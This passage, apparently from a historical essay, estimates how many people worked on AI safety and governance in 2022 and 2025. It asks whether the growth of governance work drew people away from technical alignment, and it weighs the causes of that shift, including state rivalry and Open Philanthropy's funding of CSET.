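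Both figures are rough. For 2025 the author listed organisations, looked at their websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety. This method misses academics who study safety without using the label, and can include people who work on something else. A researcher at a Cambridge centre, which was listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. A commenter on the 2022 count had heard that CSET had "well under 10 safety-focused researchers", although it employed several times that many people. Clarke guessed that 60 people worked in governance in early 2022, which is lower than 100 partly because he counted only people motivated by AI's very long-term effects.

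The 2025 exercise also produced graphs going back to 2010, but these are of limited use because they show each organisation at its present size in every year since it was founded. GovAI, for example, appears with 40 people in 2018, when it had about a dozen.

Of the groups on the 2025 lists, 34 technical ones and 19 non-technical ones began between 2016 and 2022. The technical list includes university research groups, which are often small. By one count, major machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on safety in 2019 and 48 in 2022, while the total number of accepted papers less than doubled.

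Staff inside the AI companies are harder to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a newspaper columnist's rough estimate, but the organisation counts are in the same range. The companies have far more people working to make their systems more capable.

### Whether people turned away from technical work

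Between 2016 and 2022, strategists' discussions turned from technical alignment toward governance, but both kinds of work grew. Around 2016, hardly anyone worked full-time on governance out of concern about advanced AI. By 2022, governance had perhaps a quarter of the people working on AI risk and between 15 and 34 percent of Open Philanthropy's AI grants for the year. Technical work grew a great deal too, and was still the larger field in 2022.

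Most of the change also came from people new to the field. Dafoe had studied the causes of war. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, an announcement of a talk he gave at Stanford, says work on governance must draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise". CSET's founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a military appeals judge and a scholar of cybersecurity. Few of these people would otherwise have been designing alignment methods, so hiring them did little to reduce the talent available for technical research. Money is easier to redirect than people, and CSET's funding could have gone to alignment if there had been a good enough project to spend it on.

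Technical and governance work also supported each other. GovAI says its research on "cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems and people can work together, led to a $15 million foundation. Much of that subject is technical, and it is close to what Critch had complained almost nobody studied.

### What caused the change

Arguments about racing and structural risk were one possible cause of the shift toward governance and coordination. Other possible causes were that AI was improving fast, the United States and China were becoming rivals, and a few very rich donors had taken an interest in AI risk. These explanations overlap, but their predictions differ slightly.

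Dafoe's account gives interest in technical and governance work a common origin. He told Wiblin and Harris that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo had done a great deal to make the world aware of advanced AI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, was also part of how he came to the subject himself. It can help explain why people began to take advanced AI seriously, but not why some of them decided that a technical solution would be insufficient. If impressive AI systems had been the whole cause, interest in both kinds of work should have risen together.

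Rivalry between states better explains the choice of governance. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark got a great deal of attention from national security experts, though Dafoe pointed out that Putin was commenting on science projects. GovAI was soon researching China, and one of CSET's aims was to assess technology in countries that interested American policymakers. If this explanation is right, someone would have funded such work even if nobody had worried about extinction.

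CSET also had a donor outside the AI risk community, but it gave much less than Open Philanthropy. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $2 million over two years, awarded in November 2019, for CSET to study AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics. That is $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy. One donor is weak evidence of what others would have done, but it suggests that ordinary security concerns alone would have produced a smaller centre, or a later one.

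The best evidence for the arguments is Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It says that some of the most important risks from advanced AI are accidents and "emergent effects", such as arms races or pressure to strike first. Open Philanthropy feared that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make these risks much worse, and hoped that better advice would help. This is essentially the argument about structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe published at about the same time, although Open Philanthropy didn't use that term. Open Philanthropy took the argument from a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, whose work it had supported since 2017.

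Open Philanthropy admitted on its page about the CSET grant that the grant might be premature and that drawing attention to AI could bring harmful regulation too early. A funder's public reasons can be tidier than its real ones, but a funder writing only to impress would probably have left those risks out. Its reasons also differed from those of the Biden administration, which in 2022 wanted as large a lead as possible over China, an aim much closer to the one Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would temper. Arguments may therefore explain why donors created an institution but not the policies it later served.

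The size and timing of the grant depended more on chance. Open Philanthropy thought Jason Matheny had a unique combination of government experience and concern about emerging technology, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left in 2021, but Open Philanthropy still made its second large grant that August. Muehlhauser likewise explained that yearly governance spending depended on staff time and on which opportunities turned up. If Matheny had taken another job in 2018, the yearly funding figures would look very different, even though the arguments would have been the same.

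Arguments about AI risk had helped persuade the donors to give, so the donors were not a separate cause. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. It saw few obvious ways to help, so it paid for research, institutions and training. This is a later account by the funder's own leaders, but it fits the grants. The money created jobs based on a view held by a few dozen people, and people who did not share that view could also apply.

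Events explain much more of what happened after 2022. About 40 percent of the non-technical staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations that began in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release. The largest was the European AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act and had an estimated 50 people. Britain's AI Security Institute had another 25 in governance. The European Union would almost certainly have needed officials to enforce its law even if GovAI had never existed. The earlier institutions probably had more effect on who was available when governments started hiring, since GovAI's former researchers and fellows have gone into government, think tanks and the leading AI companies.
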